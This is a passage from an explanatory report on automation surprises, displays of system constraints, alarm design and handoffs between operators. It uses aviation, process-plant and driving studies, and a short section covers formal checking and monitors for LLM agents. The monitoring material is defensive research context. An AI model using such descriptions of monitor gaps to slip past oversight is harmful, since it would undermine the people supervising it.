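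Rushby then tried the model that the training manual teaches, in which a new selection during capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode under the usual rules. This model failed in the opposite way, because a pilot who believed it would expect the aircraft to keep climbing when it descended to 25,500. No compromise between the two models can work, because the display never shows the altitude at which capture began. Pilots could in theory watch for the mode change and note the altimeter reading, but Rushby thinks this is unrealistic. He suggests adding a light that shows whether the aircraft will level off, or redesigning the autopilot so that the aircraft always goes to the newly selected altitude.

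This result is stronger than the MD-88 trace because it does not depend on guessing what one pilot believes. Any model built only from displayed information will sometimes be wrong. Mauro and colleagues asked 89 of the pilots in their study about a very similar event. Forty-nine per cent gave only acceptable explanations of why the aircraft kept climbing, and 42 per cent gave none.

### Design reviews and simulator trials

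Leveson and Palmer's method was to write a specification that people could read and then search it for features known to cause operator errors. Leveson's group sorted these features into six categories, which Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list and partly illustrate:

- **Ambiguous interfaces:** the same entry or display has different meanings in different modes.
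- **Inconsistent behaviour:** similar situations require different actions. In one example, the message "add drag" requires the pilot to act, but "reduce drag" does not.
- **Indirect mode changes:** the MD-88 autopilot's own switch to ALT CAP is an example.
- **Lack of appropriate feedback:** the display does not show the present mode or an approaching change.
- **Operator authority limits:** the system restricts what the operator can do, perhaps in an emergency that requires it.
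- **Unintended side effects:** a command does something in addition to what the operator wanted.

Leveson and Palmer examined the MD-88 specification by hand and found the indirect change to ALT CAP and its confusing effect on the capture. They warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but they did not report its altitude hold problem.

A pattern review can find problems without guessing what the operator believes. It could flag Rushby's ignored button, for example. But it also flags many harmless features, since any useful automation changes mode by itself. Comparing the system with a mental model picks out the changes that contradict a particular belief. Rodriguez and colleagues report that Leveson's group concluded from the MD-88 study that the software specification was not enough, and that they also needed a simple model of the user's view. *System theoretic process analysis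 for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) continues this line of work with a broader hazard analysis that can include software, people and organisations.

Simulator trials use real pilots, who behave more realistically than any state machine, but they cover only a small fraction of possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that exploring a simplified model completely usually finds more faults than testing part of the real system. His own two examples are only limited evidence for this, because a simulator trial had already exposed the MD-88 surprise and a crew had reported the other one, so he knew what kind of belief to model. The two traces from the repaired MD-88 design are better evidence, since Leveson and Palmer had not reported either problem.

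Model checking and simulation can also be used together. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, studied an incident on Tarom flight 381 that involved an Airbus automatic speed protection. They found that model checking alone had difficulty with such a system, and combined it with a computer simulation of the pilots and aircraft.

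### Industrial use

Most published examples come from aviation, though Bredereke and Lankenau applied their version to a robotic wheelchair. The avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota tried automated analysis on a much larger specification than Rushby's. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) used a model checker and a theorem prover, which derives conclusions from a specification by logical rules. They searched for error-prone patterns without writing a separate mental model.

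They stated properties they expected to be false. To find every way into a mode, for example, they claimed that the ways they knew were the only ones, then used the tools to look for exceptions. They started with nineteen known ways into the basic roll mode, which pilots never select directly, and ended with twenty-one. People who knew the specification well had missed the two additions, though neither seemed surprising afterwards.

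The same approach exposed a hidden mode, meaning a difference in behaviour that the display does not show. When a pilot presses the flight director switch, the mode labels may stay on or turn off, depending partly on the status of the other pilot's flight director, which appears only on that pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues thought this hidden mode was probably unimportant. They analysed a representative specification, so their study shows that the tools can handle realistic mode logic, but not that they made an airliner safer.

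### What a clean result leaves out

Finding no divergence means only that these two descriptions never disagree. Rushby presents the method as a way to search for faults and does not claim it proves there are none. He also did not know whether his MD-88 rules matched the real autopilot.

The system description has to be finite and small enough to search, which usually means leaving out numbers. Rushby reduced altitude to "near" and "arrived" in the MD-88 model, and to eleven levels in the other model. Simplifications that add impossible sequences can only cause false alarms. For example, the MD-88 model lets the aircraft arrive at an altitude before it gets near it. Leaving out an event is more dangerous. For Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a search could have exposed the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter only if the analyst had included a fault in that altimeter.

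The mental model is harder still to get right. Bredereke and Lankenau note that real mental models take a lot of work to extract and change as people learn and forget. Training material is easier to obtain but may be incomplete. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes research on the MD-11 airliner in which the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of the rules the researchers had identified. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that even an imperfect model is useful, because a problem found with it may well affect other people. That is a reason to take any divergence seriously, but not to trust a check that finds none.

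Even a correct model may not help an operator who is too busy to use it. Rushby says the method does not cover failures to recall the right model or excessive demands on attention. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment had this problem.

### Systems without a fixed list of modes

An autopilot's designers can list its modes because they wrote the rules that change them, but an AI agent built on a language model has no such list. Its next action can depend on everything it has read and done so far in the task, and the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. The first step of the procedure therefore has no definite set of modes to copy. The second step is also difficult because users typically expect the agent to do what they meant, which is hard to write as an invariant.

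*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on large language models. Fifteen used methods applied before execution, and most of these needed a finite workflow written in advance. Translating requirements into formal language was the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning.

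Researchers have tried to build the missing state machine in other ways. *ProbGuard* (2025) reduces an agent's situation to a chosen set of yes-or-no facts and estimates the probability of moving from one combination to another. In a household example, when an agent is in the kitchen with the stove off, the estimated chance that the stove will be on in the next state is about 17 per cent. The result depends on which facts the designer chose. If none of them records whether a towel is lying on the stove, a safe kitchen and a dangerous one count as the same state.

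*ATLAS* (2026) learns a model from logs of what an agent has done, using a language model to group similar actions and observations. Its example is an agent that tests computer systems by trying to break into them. Logs may not yet contain rare and dangerous behaviour, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for surprises.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, avoided this gap by learning from a simulated driver that they could test at will. Their program gave the driver different sequences of distances to the car ahead and recorded the responses to produce a model with 13 states and 52 transitions. A second program then worked out when the automation should leave the driver alone, give a hint or brake. Its safety guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the model, and the researchers had not yet applied their planned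 method for correcting the model. The model also describes only what the driver does, while a search for surprises would need a model of what the driver believes about the automation.

AI can also help write the formal model of a design. *PAT-Agent* (2025) has language models draft one from a plain-language description, then uses a checker's counterexamples to correct it until it meets the stated requirements. This saves work when someone is designing a new system, but it could hide surprises in an existing design. A counterexample may reveal a real fault, and correcting only the model would remove the evidence without fixing the design.

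Another option is to accept that the list will be incomplete. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) has designers write down the outcomes they anticipate, and a monitor flags any behaviour that falls outside all of them by more than a set margin. The monitor can catch behaviour that nobody foresaw, but only after the agent has started to act.

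## Setting constraints and deciding when a person must take over

Checking the design for possible surprises will miss some, so operators also need to see how close a running system is to something it must not or cannot do. The designer has to work out these constraints in advance and decide how early the system should call for a person as it approaches a constraint.

### Where constraints come from

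Take a water tank whose level an automatic controller regulates. At least four kinds of constraint apply to it:

| Source | Example | What happens at the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The stored water changes by inflow minus outflow | Nobody can break it, so readings that seem to break it point to a leak or a bad sensor |
| Equipment | The pump has a maximum flow, and the heater must not run in an empty tank | The equipment can do no more, or suffers damage |
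| Procedure | The level must stay below 92 per cent | The water can rise past the limit unless someone or something stops it |
| Authority | The controller may move the inlet valve but may not start the spare pump | The controller runs out of permitted actions, although the tank may still look normal |

Designers get physical constraints from the equations of the process, equipment constraints from the manufacturer's data, and procedural constraints from operating rules and regulations. Constraints on authority are often buried in the control software, and they are easy to overlook because the controller may reach its limit while the plant is still far from any of its own.

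### Ecological interface design

The best-known method for turning constraints into a display is ecological interface design. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) developed it in *Ecological Interface Design* for events that neither operators nor designers had foreseen, which they considered the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. Designers had usually listed possible faults and worked out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one, but this procedure cannot cover faults missing from the list.

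Vicente and Rasmussen proposed displaying the relationships that hold when the plant is healthy. A fault of any kind breaks at least one of them. Suppose 6 litres a second flow into a tank and 4 flow out. If the water has no other way out, the level should rise. If it falls, either water is escaping somewhere else or a reading is wrong. To notice this, the operator needs to see the inflow, outflow and level together, because the level alone would show only that the water is falling.

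Vicente and Rasmussen use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of a cue that stopped working. Operators judged the amount of cooling water in the reactor system from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This worked as long as the water elsewhere was not boiling. Once steam pockets formed, the level no longer indicated the total, but the operators kept using it and concluded they had plenty of water.

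A designer describes the same plant at several levels to find the relationships worth showing. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, work through DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant with two reservoirs. Two streams of water, each with its own pump, can feed either reservoir. The operator has six valves, two pumps and two heaters, and must keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying whatever flow customers demand.

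| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Water at the right temperature, in the amount demanded |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | The mass and energy balances of each reservoir |
| Generalized function | Standard processes | Supplying, storing, heating and cooling water |
| Physical function | Components, their settings and connections | Pumps, valves and heaters |
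| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each component is |

Reading down the table shows how the plant achieves something, and reading up shows why a component is there. The description also shows side effects. Opening a valve to raise the water level adds cold water, which also changes the temperature. Because the two streams can serve both reservoirs, a change meant for one can disturb the other.

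### Making a limit visible

Conventional control rooms gave each sensor its own dial. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to tying shoes by typing commands to two robotic arms while watching fifteen dials. The dials show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. They provide all the data, but it would be hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

Their DURESS display draws the equations instead. The mass balance of a reservoir is

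`dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ`

where `V` is the volume of water, `W_in` and `W_out` are the mass flows in and out, and `ρ` is the density of water. On the screen, the inflow is a bar along the top of a figure and the outflow a bar along the bottom. A line joins the ends of the bars, and a scale at the side gives the volume. With equal flows, the line is vertical. If the top is wider, the figure looks like a funnel that is filling up, and the slope of the line shows how fast. A similar figure shows the energy balance.

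The temperature depends on both balances:

`T = E / (V × ρ × c_p)`

Here `E` is the energy stored in the water and `c_p` is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. The display shows this relationship as a diagonal line between the two balances. Another line runs horizontally from the energy scale to the diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale, where two marks show the permitted range. Adding water makes the diagonal steeper, so the same energy gives a lower temperature. The operator can see the temperature, how far it is from either limit, and which balance is changing it.

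If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the operator should check the water flows. If the diagonal hasn't moved, the cause is in the energy balance, and the operator can check whether the input or the output has changed, and then which heat source is responsible. A blocked valve is easier to spot because its flow reads zero while its setting still reads open.

The method has three design principles, each for a different way of working. For practised movements, operators should act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve setting with the mouse. For familiar situations, in which people respond to cues by rule, each cue should correspond to one underlying constraint. The pressurizer level did not meet this requirement. For unfamiliar problems, the display should show all the levels of description so that operators don't have to keep a model of the whole plant in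 their heads.

Vicente and Rasmussen's display covers physics and equipment well. They left procedure and authority for later work, and suggested that designers might add regulations and the boundaries of safe operation as further visual layers. The flight 006 example below shows why designers worried about automation surprises should include authority.

### The DURESS experiments

Vicente and Rasmussen's first experiment compared two displays. One showed only the component settings and the variables the operator was trying to control, and the other added the flows and balances. Novices and people with expert knowledge of the underlying theory watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the final value of each variable and gave a diagnosis. In some trials the plant worked normally, in some it had a single fault, and in others it behaved randomly and broke the laws of physics.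 Participants had one session to get used to each display, no training in fault diagnosis and no feedback on their answers.

Participants, mainly the experts, diagnosed better with the fuller display. People who remembered the flows and balances accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, while memory for component settings made no significant difference. Participants remembered less in the random trials even though the display looked the same, so its visual form alone cannot explain the advantage.

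This result supports showing the balances, but it is weaker evidence about the shapes, because the fuller display also contained more information. The participants also only watched, whereas someone who has to keep a plant running has less attention to spare for diagnosis but more chances to learn from how the plant responds to their actions.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* answers some of these doubts with a longer study, in which people controlled DURESS II, an interactive version of the plant, over six months. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults, then swapped displays at the end. Overall, the ecological display helped people detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and recover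 from them faster. But individuals differed substantially, so even with a good display, operators still need training and checks on how each of them performs.

### Criticisms and replies

A common worry is that a display that combines many sensor readings into one figure may make a bad reading look convincing. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves noted that real measurements are noisy and no model of a plant is exact, so the balances will never agree perfectly, even in normal operation. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, tested this by gradually increasing the noise in selected sensors of a third version, DURESS III. The group with the ecological display reached its targets faster at every level of noise.

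A sensor can be steadily wrong rather than noisy, like the left altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. An experiment by Reising and Sanderson (2004) is more relevant to that kind of fault. It found that an ecological display gave the best diagnosis of failures when the simulated plant had enough instruments to check one reading against another. The display's advantage therefore depends partly on spending on sensors.

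Burns (2000) found that people detected sensor faults fastest with a display that loosely integrated related information, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. This is a good reason to keep separate warnings in a plant that has an ecological display, so that the warnings alert operators and the display helps them work out the cause.

Vicente and Rasmussen's claim that analysis alone can settle what a display should contain is harder to accept, because analysis can leave things out. They think experiments are needed only to decide what form the information should take. But they concede that if a lace broke in the shoe-tying example, the operator would want to know its tension, which no dial shows because the designer did not think it relevant. They reply that the laws of physics and the available equipment limit what an operator can do about any fault,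 and that the display represents both. This is reasonable for a water tank with known equations but less convincing where designers don't know the constraints, and Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that their method cannot work in those cases.

They also considered it an open question whether ecological interface design would work outside process control. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) write in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that it needs adapting for aircraft and cars. Pilots do little diagnosis in flight. They reconfigure the aircraft, manage what still works and find somewhere to land. They also plan over seconds, minutes and hours at once, but most ecological displays built so far for vehicles cover only one of those time spans. Because cockpit instruments and pilot training are standardised, a new display must start as an addition to the existing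 ones, which limits how much it can simplify.

*Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) acknowledges that work on these displays, including its authors' own, had led to usability concerns and misconceptions about the method. It predicts that the word "ecological" will become redundant as designers focus on helping people think productively about a problem. The strongest evidence so far is for a narrower use, helping practised people control a simulated process plant and handle its faults.

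### Silent compensation

Operators most need to see a constraint when automation is hiding how close they are to it. Woods and Sarter describe how automation can silently compensate for a growing disturbance. The controller corrects harder, and the quantity the operator is watching stays normal, until the controller can correct no further or the operator disconnects it for some other reason. The operator must then handle the full disturbance at once. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control.

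On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost thrust. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1986 accident report, the autopilot stayed on while the crew dealt with the engine.

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot flying by hand would normally counter this with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail. The autopilot could not use the rudder in cruise, so it kept the wings roughly level using only the roll controls on the wings. As the aircraft slowed, those controls became less effective, and the autopilot had to move them further and further. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed.

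When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the autopilot was already commanding nearly as much left roll as it could, and nobody had applied the rudder. The aircraft rolled to the right, entered cloud and dived, losing about 30,000 feet in roughly two and a half minutes before the crew regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured, and the severely damaged aircraft landed at San Francisco.

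The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, and that over-reliance on the autopilot was a contributing factor. The main sign of the growing problem was the position of the control wheels, which the autopilot had turned well to the left. This sign was easy to miss because pilots don't normally read a wheel's angle as a measure of how much capacity the autopilot has left.

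The constraint that mattered was the autopilot's lack of authority over the rudder. The aircraft still had plenty of rudder, and a person could have used it at any time. A display of the autopilot's remaining roll control would have shown the margin shrinking while the wings were still nearly level.

### Staged notice

Woods and Sarter argue that an alarm set to sound at a single threshold, such as 90 per cent of the automation's authority, usually comes too late or too early. They compare the automation with a human colleague, who would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold long before losing control of it. In an open workplace, a supervisor might also notice the colleague's extra effort and ask about it.

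They therefore recommend alerts that escalate in stages, starting when the automation is having trouble, taking extreme action or moving towards the end of its range, or when two controllers are competing for the same control surface. Ordinary activity should not trigger them. For example, a sound that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's trim would be on so often that crews would stop listening, and it might start at the worst moment of an emergency.

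For the display itself, Woods and Sarter ask for feedback of a different kind from the usual mode labels:

- **Transitions:** it should make changes and events stand out, where a label shows only the current setting.
- **Future behaviour:** it should show what the automation will do next, and when.
- **Patterns:** a pilot should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading several values and combining them.

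On flight 006, a bar showing how much of the available roll control was in use, with a marker for where it would be in a minute at the current rate, would have met all three requirements. This design is hypothetical, and we can't know whether the crew would have noticed it. Woods and Sarter don't promise that crews would notice their own proposals either. They say the strength, timing and prominence of each stage need to be worked out through prototypes and trials with crews. They also warn against adding a new indicator for every past accident, because indicators compete for attention.

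They also object to designs that offer only full automation or full manual control. An operator who takes over everything as a situation deteriorates loses the automation's help when the workload is highest. Sometimes it is better to let the operator redirect the automation or take over one part of the task. On flight 006, this might have meant a pilot applying rudder while the autopilot kept the wings level.

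### How much time is left

Staged notice still needs a schedule. The basic calculation is

`available time = margin / rate of change`

where the margin is the distance to the limit. The operator must hear about the problem while the available time is at least as long as the time he or she needs.

Suppose a tank has a limit of 92 per cent, the level is rising by 1.5 percentage points a minute, and an operator needs 5 minutes to understand the problem and stop the rise. In 5 minutes the level will rise by 7.5 points, so the alert has to come by 84.5 per cent. The result changes with the rate:

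| Rate of rise (points a minute) | Latest level for the alert | Time left if the alarm is fixed at 84.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 15 minutes |
| 1.5 | 84.5% | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 77% | 2.5 minutes |

This arithmetic explains the complaint that fixed thresholds trigger alarms too early or too late. At the slow rate, the operator gets an alarm about something that can wait. At the fast rate, the alarm comes when half the time the operator needs has already passed.

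The 5 minutes must include everything that has to happen before the level stops rising. If the valve takes 2 minutes to close after the operator acts, the operator needs 7 minutes, and the alert moves down to 81.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes a steady rate. On flight 006, the autopilot's margin probably shrank faster as the aircraft slowed, so a straight-line forecast made early would have overestimated the time left.

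The rate is also hard to measure. If each reading of the level can be wrong by half a point, two readings a minute apart could give a rate anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 points a minute, which would put the alert between 89.5 and 79.5 per cent. Readings 5 minutes apart narrow the alert range to between 85.5 and 83.5 per cent, but they are slower to show a sudden change. A sensible design would therefore keep a fixed alarm as a backup.

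The same formula can set when each stage begins. With the level rising at 1.5 points a minute, the display might highlight the trend at 77 per cent, when 10 minutes remain, and call the operator at 84.5 per cent, when 5 minutes remain. At 89 per cent, with 2 minutes left, the system might close the inlet automatically if nobody has acted. Automatic closure only makes sense if it is safe and quick enough, and operators have to know about it beforehand, or it becomes another indirect mode change.

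Van Paassen and colleagues describe an aircraft display for avoiding terrain that includes a "time-to-maneuver" box. The box accounts for the few seconds the aircraft needs to reach a steady climb after the pilot pulls up, so the pilot can compare the terrain ahead with what the aircraft can do.

### How long a takeover takes

The time an operator needs to take over is harder to estimate than the time available. Most measurements come from automated driving, where researchers ask drivers in a simulator to take over from the car. They usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

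*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages.

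If a car gives every driver the average time, many of them will be too late, so designers have to plan for the slow end of that spread. Many of the laboratory figures are also optimistic because participants get practice. A participant who has had three takeover requests in half an hour expects another, while a real driver may have gone months without one.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A driver who responds quickly to an urgent request may therefore have skipped checks that they would have made with more time.

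Drivers can take hold of the controls before they understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the scenes got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants only watched, so a driver who also has to steer may need longer.

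Drivers can take even longer to regain good control of the car. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to stabilise their steering.

| What the driver has achieved | Typical time in these studies |
|---|---|
| First steering or braking | About 3 seconds on average, with a very wide range |
| A fair idea of where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
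| A good idea of how fast they are moving | 20 seconds or more |
| Stable steering | 35 to 40 seconds |

These figures come from different experiments, so they do not form a single timeline, but they show that 3 seconds is too short for anything except a simple reaction such as braking. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 90 metres in 3 seconds and 600 metres in 20. If its sensors can detect obstacles only 200 metres ahead, it cannot give the driver 20 seconds' warning of an unexpected one at that speed. It has to deal with the obstacle itself or drive more slowly.

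Designers should not apply takeover times from driving to other work. Bainbridge's process operators came in early to get a feel for the plant, which took minutes rather than seconds. What operators are given at takeover also affects how long they need to understand the situation, so designers should measure that time with the actual handoff.

### Too many alarms

Process plants discovered a drawback of earlier and more frequent warnings when computers made alarms cheap to add. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997 as *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

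An electrical storm that morning had disturbed the plant. Later, the control system showed the outlet valve on one vessel as open when it was shut. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could not leave by its normal route. After hours of attempts to recover the process, liquid entered a flare line, the pipework that carries waste gas away to be burned. The line broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

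In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Even a clear warning would have been hard to pick out, and acknowledging the alarms took time the operators needed to work out what was wrong. Engineers call this an alarm flood. It tends to happen when operators have the least time to deal with it, because one fault disturbs many connected parts of a plant, each with its own alarm threshold.

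The investigators also criticised the displays for giving no overview of the process, and recommended that overviews include mass balances where appropriate. Vicente and Rasmussen had put this kind of information into their funnel. A figure showing a large inflow and no outflow would have pointed to the closed valve, whatever the valve's indicator showed.

Industry guidance now gives figures for how many alarms one operator can handle. EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British-based association of equipment users, treats an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes in normal operation as likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, treats about 6 an hour as acceptable, about 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage, and more than 10 in 10 minutes as the start of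 an alarm flood. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times that rate.

These are rules of thumb drawn largely from experience in industry. A low average alarm rate can hide a dangerous burst. The rules also count alarms without regard to how hard they are to handle, and ten alarms with the same simple cause may be less trouble than two that contradict each other.

ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator, so staged notice is compatible with a low alarm rate. In the tank example, the highlighted trend at 77 per cent requires no immediate action, so it should appear quietly on the display. Only the call at 84.5 per cent needs to be an alarm. Basing that call on the time remaining also avoids alarms when the level is high but steady, though a fast and noisy estimate of the rate could cause false alarms of another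 kind.

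## Carrying out the handoff

Even when an alarm brings the operator to the controls in time, the operator still has to find out what is happening, and everyone involved has to know who is in charge. The same applies when one shift relieves another or one AI agent passes a half-finished task to another.

Control room staff hand over to each other every day. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) used notes from 422 hours of observation to look for 21 handoff strategies at space shuttle mission control in Texas, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. A typical handoff took between 1 and 15 minutes. Staff used 19 of the strategies in at least one setting, though they used some only when they saw a need.

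### Five steps

Most of these strategies fit into five steps:

1. Check that the moment is suitable.
2. Pass on the state of the system and the plans for it.
3. Let the receiver question both.
4. Transfer responsibility so that nobody doubts who has it.
5. Watch what happens afterwards.

In all four settings, people finished short critical activities before handing over. Long delays were rare, but one in mission control lasted several hours because nobody had diagnosed a fault in an auxiliary power unit. Staff also waited until after the handoff to start new actions. Everywhere except the ambulance centre, rules or custom kept interruptions to a minimum. Automation that is running out of authority may not be able to wait for a good moment, which is another reason to call the operator early.

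The person taking over usually reviewed the situation before the conversation began. Nuclear operators "walked the board", reviewing the panels and alarms, and most staff also read the recent log entries. The two people could then talk mainly about what the displays left out. Toronto dispatchers did not normally list the positions of their ambulances, because a map showed them. They mentioned an ambulance if the map showed it in the wrong place or if it had a broken stretcher.

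Mission controllers also passed on their team's views about possible changes of plan. One outgoing controller thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during re-entry. The incoming controller knew the recommendation and the reason for it, so he could defend it if the question came up again. The observers saw controllers pass on views like this in every mission control handoff, but saw no equivalent in the other settings.

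An omission at this step can be disastrous. In 1995, surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient, Willie King. According to Patterson and colleagues, one contributing factor was that the nurse handing over did not tell the next nurse that a clerk had entered the wrong leg for the operation.

Questions give the receiver a chance to catch such errors. A newcomer has not spent hours with the same explanation and may notice that it no longer fits. In 16 mission control handoffs, observers counted 75 questions, of which eight were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The rest opened a topic, asked for details or confirmed something. That is only one error-detecting question for every two handoffs, but a single one can keep a mistaken diagnosis from reaching the next shift. A newcomer's perspective alone may not be enough, as in Rankin and colleagues' fuel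 example, where the captain came back to the cockpit, heard that there was a leak and agreed.

All the handoffs in the four settings were spoken and face to face, so the receiver could ask questions. On some hospital wards, nurses instead recorded their reports on tape for the next shift. Every nurse on the ward heard about every patient this way, but they couldn't ask questions. Patterson and colleagues suggest keeping the tape and adding a short meeting between the outgoing and incoming nurses. A written summary from an AI agent has the same weakness unless the receiver can question the agent or check its sources.

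Physical signs showed who was responsible. In the nuclear plants, the incoming operator took the outgoing operator's seat. In mission control, the incoming controller began answering the audio channel. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in one's headphones too early, because this was a sign of taking over. Until the update was complete, the outgoing person remained in charge. Patterson and colleagues propose that the nurses hand over an object such as a phone or an index card. Software can do something similar by letting only one person or agent hold a task at a time and displaying the holder's name.

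Mission control scheduled an hour's overlap, so the outgoing controller could watch the new one at work and correct misunderstandings. Elsewhere, people stayed on only if the situation was unusual or the newcomer needed training. In mission control and the ambulance centre, colleagues also overheard the handoffs and could speak up if something differed from what they knew.

Patterson and colleagues recorded which strategies people used but did not test whether the strategies worked. Their list came partly from earlier research in mission control, which probably helps explain why mission control used the most. Three strategies appeared only there: explaining the team's views on changes of plan, writing a summary beforehand, and briefing on-call staff every day. Staff reported using one of the 19 strategies, reviewing automatic logs of sensor changes, but nobody saw them do it. The observers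 had also made their notes for other studies and could have missed things. The five steps therefore describe what careful people do, with a plausible reason for each.

### Readback and a fixed order

The observers never saw two of the listed strategies. One was readback, in which the receiver repeats the information so the other person can check it. The other was going through the topics in the same order every time. Hospitals have since tested both as part of a larger programme.

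*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial of I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. I-PASS is a fixed list of topics for doctors in training to cover when they hand over a patient: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Synthesis is a form of readback in which the receiver restates the main points.

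Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and counted again over the same six months a year later. The doctors had a two-hour workshop, practised in simulations and received feedback from senior staff, and the hospitals built the list into their handoff documents. Research nurses searched patient records, orders and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

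| Per 100 admissions | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by an error | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent, and the harm they caused fell by 30 per cent. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals working without I-PASS over the same months, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The research nurses also knew which period they were working in. But harm that did not involve an error hardly changed, and it would probably have fallen too if the patients had been less ill in the second period or the nurses had searched less thoroughly.

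Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. At two of the others the rate rose, from 22.1 to 26.0 and from 19.0 to 20.2 per 100 admissions, although chance could explain both increases. Handoffs improved at all nine, so better handoffs did not reliably lead to fewer recorded errors. The trial also can't show how much readback or the fixed order contributed, because the hospitals introduced them together with the training, the documents and a publicity campaign.

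Nobody in the control rooms tried readback or a fixed order and found it useless, so the observations there do not contradict I-PASS. Patterson and colleagues point out that hospital staff have no display that shows the state of all their patients at a glance, so they have to convey more in words. In the I-PASS trial, a doctor handed over about 11 patients in one session. A standard list probably helps more there than it would for a nuclear operator who has just read every panel. This explanation is untested, but it suggests using a fixed order and a restatement wherever the receiver cannot check the system directly.

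### Taking over without a jump

In process control, an operator who has been setting a valve by hand may want the automatic controller to take over. If the controller calculates a different valve position, the valve will jump at the switch. Engineers call a switch without this jump "bumpless transfer".

A simple controller works out its output as

`output = stored term + gain × error`

The error is the difference between the setpoint (the value the process should have) and the measured value. The gain determines how strongly the controller reacts to the error. The stored term builds up from past errors and lets the controller hold the valve open at a steady position when the error is zero. During manual operation, the stored term may no longer match the valve's position.

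Take a gain of 2, an error of 3 and a valve that the operator is holding at 60 per cent. If the stored term is 40, the controller's first output is 40 + 2 × 3 = 46, and the valve suddenly closes by 14 points. To avoid this, the controller resets the stored term just before it takes over:

`stored term = manual output − gain × error`

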